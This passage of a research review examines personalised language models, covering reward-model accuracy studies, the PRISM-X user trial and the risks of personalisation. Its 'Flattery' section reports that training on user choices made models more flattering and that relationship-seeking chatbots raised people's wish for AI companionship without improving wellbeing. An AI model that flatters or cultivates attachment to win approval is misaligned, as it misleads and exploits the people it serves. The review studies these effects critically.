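| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

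On both datasets, the pooled model is about as accurate for people it wasn't trained on as for people it was. PAL was worse than the pooled model on both datasets, and LoRe was worse on PRISM. Three other methods give the model a person's past choices or a description based on them. They scored between 63.4 and 64.5 per cent on unseen PRISM users, about the same as the pooled model.

Meta Reward Modeling did best. The paper's headline improvement of about 1.5 per cent is a relative gain over the best competing method, and it comes from the version with newer embeddings, while most competitors used older ones. With the older embeddings, the method beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on unseen PRISM users and 1.2 points on unseen Reddit annotators. The 20 splits reuse the same people, so the paper's significance tests don't show whether the gain would hold with different people.

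Much of the method's advantage may come from a better shared model rather than from personalisation. The researchers also varied the number of features and found that going from one to two helped only slightly, and adding more didn't help. With one feature, a person's weight multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can't change which response scores higher unless it changes sign. One small step is unlikely to do that, so the one-feature version makes nearly the same predictions for everyone.

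However, accuracy for unseen users rose with the number of their own choices available for calibration. But when the researchers fitted each user's weights without the shared starting weights, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell to 63.1 per cent, below the pooled model. The paper's main tables don't give the accuracy of the starting weights before calibration, so they don't show how much of the gain came from those weights and how much from personal calibration.

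#### The worst-served users

The paper also reports accuracy for the users whom each model predicts worst. On unseen PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling with the older embeddings was right 37.9 per cent of the time for the worst tenth and 53.2 per cent for the worst half. Without the extra weight on badly predicted users, the figures were 37.2 and 52.7 per cent. Accuracy for the worst tenth was therefore below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, with or without the extra weight. The paper reports that the method beat all its competitors on both groups.

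Most of that shortfall could be chance, because each PRISM user has few test choices. If every user had a true accuracy of 65 per cent and 15 independent test pairs, the worst tenth would average 43 per cent and the worst half 55 per cent. The reported figures are lower, which suggests that true accuracy differs between people, with a standard deviation of roughly nine points, assuming 15 independent pairs per user.

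### A null result on Community Alignment

Reward Basis Decomposition, by Eldagla and colleagues, makes it possible to measure the personal part of a model directly. It writes each person's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is shared by everyone and δ_u is how person u departs from it. Weights can be negative. After fitting the model, researchers can set every δ_u to zero and see how much accuracy changes. Everything else stays the same, so the change is the contribution of the personal terms.

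Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 Community Alignment annotators, each with at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median annotator had 225 pairs, from about 75 choices. They held out whole conversation turns for testing, so pairs from the same choice never appeared in both training and test data.

The pretrained reward model was right on 64 per cent of the held-out pairs, and Reward Basis Decomposition was three percentage points better. The personal terms contributed nothing to this improvement. They changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs.

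Two further checks made a technical explanation less likely. The model's penalty on large personal terms might have suppressed real differences, but removing it left the contribution at −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 pairs didn't produce a gain either.

With only one feature, a person with a negative weight gets the opposite of everyone else's predictions. The weight was negative in 13 of 1,000 fits, so the fits rarely showed a person whose choices were opposite to the shared pattern overall.

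#### New people

To test the model on new people, Eldagla and colleagues trained it on 140 annotators and froze everything except δ_u. They then fitted δ_u to between 5 and 50 pairs from each of the other 60 annotators. The last column gives the mean change and its standard deviation over three runs, in percentage points.

| Pairs from the new person | Shared weights only | With personal terms | Change |
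|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting the model to each person never improved its predictions, and with few pairs, the personal terms fitted noise. The shared weights alone beat the pretrained reward model by 2.9 points on these 60 people, about the same gain as on people in the training data.

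Another check split all 941 annotators with at least 100 pairs into two halves. Shared weights fitted to one half were right on 67.0 per cent of the other half's held-out pairs, 0.2 points lower than the 67.2 per cent for weights fitted to that other half. Changing the dataset lowered accuracy far more. In a separate test on a single split, weights fitted to PRISM scored 59.8 per cent on Community Alignment, below the pretrained reward model's 63.6 per cent, while weights fitted to Community Alignment scored 70.5 per cent. Testing on new people from the same dataset does not measure this drop.

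#### Planted preferences

A null result could mean that there were no personal preferences to find or that the method couldn't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on preferences they had created themselves.

They simulated 60 users who all judged responses from the same pool. A model fitted to a single user predicted that user's choices correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a shared model. When one user's model was tested on another user's choices, it was right 58 per cent of the time. The advantage of a user's own model over someone else's averaged 40 percentage points over four runs, but it was about zero on the real choices in PRISM and Community Alignment.

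They then planted preferences in real PRISM data. They picked a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along that direction. With about 15 pairs per user, personal models reached 88 per cent and the shared model 57 per cent. The method can therefore find strong preferences even with the small amount of data per person in PRISM.

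But the planted preferences were very strong. Even the weakest shifted each pair by half the typical distance between two responses, all in one direction. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and if an ordinary difference between two responses were spread evenly over them, its component in any one direction would be only a sixty-fourth of its length. The planted signal would then be about 32 times as large as that component.

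Eldagla and colleagues accept that the controls don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent in some other way. They limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from two datasets with embeddings from one reward model. Even with simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences. The researchers also used only English choices, which left out any differences in taste between annotators who wrote in different languages.

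#### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

While comparing their method with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's released code. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the language model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets.

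The fault affected both the training and test data, so held-out accuracy was about 98 per cent. When both responses had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, about the same as the pretrained reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published accuracies. Barreto and colleagues had cited LoRe's results as further support for the shared-feature design, but those results are now weaker evidence for it.

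Testing on people left out of training would not have exposed the error, because the brackets reveal the answer for a new person just as well. Comparing the accuracy with a noise ceiling would have exposed it. In the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, people repeated their own choices only 68 per cent of the time, so 98 per cent accuracy on choices between chatbot answers should have looked suspicious. The error doesn't seem to affect *One Adapts to Any*, where LoRe scored 63 per cent on PRISM.

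Eldagla and colleagues fixed a second error. LoRe is supposed to keep its features close to the scoring direction of the pretrained reward model, but the released code loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead. After both corrections, LoRe still did badly on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5 per cent of its training pairs correctly but only 61 per cent of new ones, about three points below the pretrained reward model.

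### Examples in a prompt instead of weights

A language model can also personalise its predictions by reading examples of a person's judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of responses from the HH dataset. They judged which response was more helpful in one task and which was less harmful in the other, or chose "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, who each judged 100 pairs. Of these, 40 were available to the model as examples and 60 were used to test its predictions.

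Four language models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the judgements after seeing one, two, four or eight examples. Some examples also included a log of how the annotator had used the interface, or the explanation of the choice that the annotator gave aloud while watching a replay afterwards.

To isolate the effect of using a person's own examples, He and colleagues replaced them with other people's. Averaged over all models and numbers of examples, accuracy was higher with the person's own examples, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The advantage was largest with four to eight examples. Average accuracy was low, at 48 per cent on harmlessness and 51 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among three options.

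Always guessing the person's own most common label, a much simpler method, did about as well as the language models. It beat them by 1.9 points on harmlessness. On helpfulness, the language models were ahead by 4.2 points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The choice of examples may partly explain this. He and colleagues balanced them between neutral judgements and clear preferences wherever possible, so the examples did not show how often the person chose neutral. That was useful information, since 44 per cent of harmlessness judgements were neutral. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the share of neutral judgements on one task correlated at 0.73 with the share on the other.

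He and colleagues also looked at pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The language models predicted the annotator's exact label for 36.7 per cent of these pairs on harmlessness and 36.0 per cent on helpfulness. They point out that a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong on these pairs. But random guessing would be right a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the models had learned anything about individual annotators.

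Adding spoken explanations to the examples helped most, raising average accuracy from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent on harmlessness and from 50.1 to 53.7 per cent on helpfulness, while adding interface logs lowered it. The set-up that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, was 9.9 and 5.8 points more accurate than the same model without examples. They picked it from 64 combinations using the same test judgements, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new data.

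### Do the results conflict?

The tests differ in whose choices they used, how much each person contributed and what the personalised model had to beat.

| Test | People | Data from each person | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated | 10 to 90 choices | Separate pooled model | 8 to 16 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | Real, unseen | Half of the person's data | Separate pooled model | 0.7 |
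| *One Adapts to Any*, Reddit | Real, unseen | 50 pairs | Separate pooled model | 1.2 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Real, seen | About 135 training pairs | Same model without personal terms | −0.1 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Real, unseen | 5 to 50 pairs | Same model without personal terms | −1.2 to −0.3 |
| He and colleagues | Real, unseen | 1 to 8 examples | Other people's examples | 2.8 to 4.4 |

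Real people's tastes may differ less from one another than those of simulated people who always prefer fewer adverbs, and their choices may be less consistent. These are the likelier reasons why personalisation helped with simulated people but not real ones. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since ten choices were enough for an eight-point gain with simulated people, while about 135 pairs each brought no gain in Community Alignment. A lack of variety in the responses can't fully explain the null result either, because the first set of responses in each Community Alignment conversation was deliberately made diverse.

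The two sets of results for PRISM are compatible because the baselines differ. Eldagla and colleagues used the same model with only its personal terms switched off. The baseline for Meta Reward Modeling was a pooled model trained in a different way, so the gain of 0.7 points includes any improvement in the shared part of the model. Calibrating Meta Reward Modeling with another user's choices, as He and colleagues did with their examples, would show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

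The gains He and colleagues found are larger, but their task was different. A model could improve by learning which pairs a person considers tied, even if it learned nothing about which response the person prefers. In HUMAINE, a rater's history helped predict ties more than winners. The explanations in He and colleagues' study may also have revealed reasons that the choices alone don't.

Reward Basis Decomposition and Meta Reward Modeling both rely on fixed embeddings from a reward model trained on pooled data, but results from Barreto and colleagues, who trained their whole language model with rater labels, suggest that features from pooled training may not capture how people differ. If pooled training discarded the relevant information, personal weights could not recover it. The planted preferences don't show whether this happened, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them within the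 same embeddings. A direct test would be to retrain the whole language model on Community Alignment with rater labels, then compare its predictions for held-out annotators before and after calibration.

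## Trials in which people use personalised models

Unlike the models in offline tests, a personalised chatbot has to write new responses, and those responses have to benefit the person who reads them. Predicting that person's preferences more accurately doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will write good responses or that the person will benefit from them.

People can prefer things that don't help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. Participants said which plan they expected to help more, then followed one picked at random. Their accuracy and speed were mostly the same whether or not they got the plan they preferred. Choosing plans with a model that predicted these preferences perfectly would have helped them little more than choosing at random. On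 one question, most people preferred a plan that told them to find a director's "biggest box office hit", but five of those who followed it ended up on the wrong page.

The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52 per cent of maths questions and 56 per cent of trivia questions. The true agreement may be higher, because only about seven people followed each plan, too few to tell reliably which of two plans helped more. The comparison of people who did and didn't get their preferred plan avoids this problem. But these questions have right answers, and in a conversation about someone's values, whether the person likes the response may be much of what matters.

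In a live trial, people use personalised models and researchers measure the results. Researchers can assign models at random or hide which model is which, so that differences in the results come from the models.

### PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* describes an experiment from September 2025 in which 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries tried models trained on the choices they had made in late 2023. Each participant compared four models:

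- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model.
- The pooled model was the base model after further training, by DPO, on PRISM participants' choices without rater labels.
- The personal model was trained on the same choices with rater labels. It learned a code for each participant, as long as ten tokens (pieces of words), which the software placed before the prompt. Each code mixed shared components using personal weights, much as reward-feature models do.
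- The prompted model was the base model, or a version with 70 billion parameters, with a description of the participant in its instructions. Some descriptions gave only demographics such as age, gender and employment. Others added a summary of the participant's preferences, written by GPT-4o.

Participants completed four trials without knowing which model was which. In each trial, they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four answers and picked their favourite. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Three trials used PRISM's three kinds of conversation, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered.

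The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Share of first answers picked | Odds of being picked, relative to base | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | +$0.33 |
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +$0.43 |
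| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) | −$0.22 |

The pooled model raised ratings by three quarters as much as the personal model did. The 1.46-point difference between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.035). If the standard error of this difference is the same as for the other ratings, its confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.8 points.

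For first answers, the personal model's odds of being picked were 1.12 times the pooled model's, so in a direct contest people would pick the personal model about 53 per cent of the time. This difference was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.054). After the full conversations, the two models didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

Much of the advantage over the base model came from longer answers. First answers averaged 355 characters for the pooled and personal models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. At that rate, the 49-character difference from the base model would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which would account for most of the pooled model's advantage. After adjustment for length, the personal model still did significantly better than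 the base model on first choices, rankings and ratings, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

The poor result for prompting seems to come mainly from the demographic descriptions. Conversation ratings averaged 52 with demographic descriptions and 59 with preference summaries. The personal model averaged 65, which implies about 59 for the base model. Telling a model someone's age, gender and employment seems to have made it worse, while summarising their preferences made little difference. *PRISM-X* calls the differences between the prompted versions minimal, but the seven-point gap is larger than the personal model's gain of about six points over the base model. The paper says that larger commercial models probably make better use of such prompts.

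#### Known people and old choices

All 530 participants had already contributed choices to the PRISM dataset, so the experiment tests new conversations with people already in the data. It doesn't measure how much prediction differs for people who aren't. For someone new, the personalised model has only a generic code, which represents tastes that the training participants shared.

The pooled model may also have been partly personalised. *PRISM-X* points out that if participants returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier, those subjects could have identified them, as in the earlier marathon example. But the pooled model's advantage over the base model was not significantly different on emotional wellbeing, which was new to everyone, than on the other subjects, and this counts against the explanation. A more direct test would be to leave each participant's choices out of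 the pooled training data and see whether that participant's ratings fell.

The effect of the two-year gap is unknown, because no group tried the models soon after making their choices. Over that time, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 per cent, and the share who had never used one fell from 19 to 2 per cent. Their stated preferences changed less. 92 per cent agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their views when they were shown it again, and 47 per cent edited it, by 121 characters on average.

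Someone who agrees with a general description of their tastes might no longer pick the same responses. If tastes did change, the personal model probably lost more accuracy than the pooled one, because individual changes partly cancel out in an average. Training on recent choices might therefore give the personal model a larger advantage than it had in the experiment.

### Simulated users and real ones

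Researchers often test personalised models on simulated users, which are language models told to act as a particular person. *PRISM-X* checked this method by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on their demographics and self-descriptions. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations and then ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

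| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Favourite was in first position | Favourite was in last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Participant | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |

The 68.8 per cent in the last row is how often a participant's highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first. Participants made both judgements in the same sitting, so this figure doesn't show how stable their preferences were over time.

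The models' overall scores from simulated users correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with those from real participants, but with only four models this is a weak test. When GPT-4o was given the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the participants' order. Simulation therefore reproduced the large differences between methods but was unreliable on the small difference between the pooled and personal models, which measures the value of personalisation. GPT-4o also predicted individual participants' favourites poorly, and the order in which the models were presented strongly influenced its rankings. A newer or specially trained simulator might do better.

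Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested their method only on simulated students. Their system chooses between six tutoring styles and learns from each student's choices. It removed 44 to 48 per cent of the avoidable loss that came from showing students random pairs of styles. Two of the researchers checked 204 comparisons and agreed with the simulated students 73 to 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with each other. But the researchers were also guessing what a simulated student would want, so their agreement doesn't show that the method would suit real students.

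A trial can show whether personalisation suits its participants only if the responses are personalised for them. In one study from *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people preferred the personalised response in 62 per cent of comparisons. The responses were personalised for synthetic characters, so the result shows that people generally liked them better, not that they suited each participant's own taste.

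### Other trials with real users

Few researchers test personalisation on its intended users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a leading language-technology conference in 2025 and found that only two included studies with real users (*Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, 2026).

Balepur and colleagues also interviewed 21 computer scientists who tried a personalised research assistant. The assistant inferred a profile from five papers each person chose, suggested ways to adapt its answer and then wrote a report. Participants were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced. Their complaints included nine common kinds of error that the team's automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated someone's expertise and suggestions that were too narrow. The team then had four language models predict which outputs users had disliked, and none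 did better than always guessing the more common label. The interviews didn't compare the assistant with an unpersonalised one, so the satisfaction rate doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation.

Two larger trials did make that comparison. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned some participants a version that could use their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access to earlier chats and 33 without. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend, by 3 points out of 100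 (95 per cent interval 0.5 to 5.5).

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found similar results with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's a profile based on a long survey, and a third's nothing personal. Personalisation didn't significantly change how close participants felt to the chatbot, or how competent or useful they found it. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

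After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know someone can feel intrusive. But the memory version had no stored information to use in the first session, and they acknowledge in a note that the instructions to personalise may explain the difference.

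Both trials put personal information into the prompt, and neither trained a model on people's choices. Their results therefore fit the finding in *PRISM-X* that prompting performed weakly, but they don't contradict the small gain it found from personal training.

### What personalisation can cost

#### Preferences in the wrong place

An assistant that remembers a preference may apply it where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The assistant recalls the preference because it and the request both concern music, and recommends fast tracks.

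Their benchmark pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. For each pair, a model must decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. When the right decision was to ignore it, people were correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 per cent for GPT-4.1, 12 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people ignored all of them in 75 per cent of cases, while no model did so in more than 12 per cent. The instructions told the models to consider whether each preference applied.

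Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results don't clearly support this, since Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst with a single preference. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and preferences, although human annotators checked the test set. The problem seems partly fixable, since a method that first infers what the user wants from the wording of the request resolved nearly 80 per cent of the bad cases the team had collected from a commercial assistant.

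#### Flattery

In *PRISM-X*, training on people's choices made models more flattering. A language model scored every conversation for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The pooled and personal models together scored 0.50 higher on flattery than the other two models, and 0.63 higher on behaving like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings when models showed more of either trait. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.25 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.82 to 2.69).

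Preferences from a single session can overstate how much people will like a chatbot's behaviour later. Kirk and colleagues also varied how hard their chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. In the first session, versions that sought a relationship were 11 points more engaging than versions that avoided one, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve wellbeing, yet they increased people's wish for AI companionship.

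#### Personal data

Personalisation also requires people to share information about themselves, and they are less comfortable sharing some kinds than others. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that use explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53. Personal training needs only ratings that people give deliberately, so it is among the more acceptable methods.

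Profiles can take people more work and reveal more about them. Akbulut and colleagues used a survey that took a median of 26 minutes and covered life events, hobbies and psychological traits. Personal disclosures in people's messages increased faster from day to day with the memory version, although participants didn't report sharing more. A model may also infer things that people haven't disclosed. When Balepur and colleagues checked profiles on synthetic test data, they found one suggesting that the writer wasn't a native English speaker, based on awkward phrasing in a set of papers.

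### Limits on personalisation, or one standard for everyone

In a 2024 article, *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale argue that adapting models to individuals could help people whose values a small group of developers would overlook. Without limits, it could also enable profiling and the exploitation of vulnerable people. They leave open what the limits should be and who should set them.

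A chatbot could use personal data to adapt its tone, its level of detail and the background knowledge it assumes, while still giving everyone the same facts and following the same safety rules. Users could also have control over their data. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people see and delete what they have shared.

A single model for everyone requires no personal profiles and is easier to check, because outsiders can test that one model and know how it treats all its users. The pooled model's results in *PRISM-X* suggest that most of the benefit is available without storing anything about individuals.

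As with accuracy, an average gain can hide large differences between people. The personal model's extra 1.5 rating points could come from a gain of 15 points for a tenth of people and nothing for the rest. In that case, only a minority with unusual tastes would be worse off with a single model for everyone, and the small average gain would be a poor reason to deny them a personalised one.

A single standard for everyone also doesn't prevent flattery if developers derive it from what people pick. One person may sincerely prefer a chatbot that always agrees with them, and a majority may too. A limit on flattery, for personalised and non-personalised models alike, therefore has to be based on something other than people's immediate choices, such as how they are doing after a month of use.
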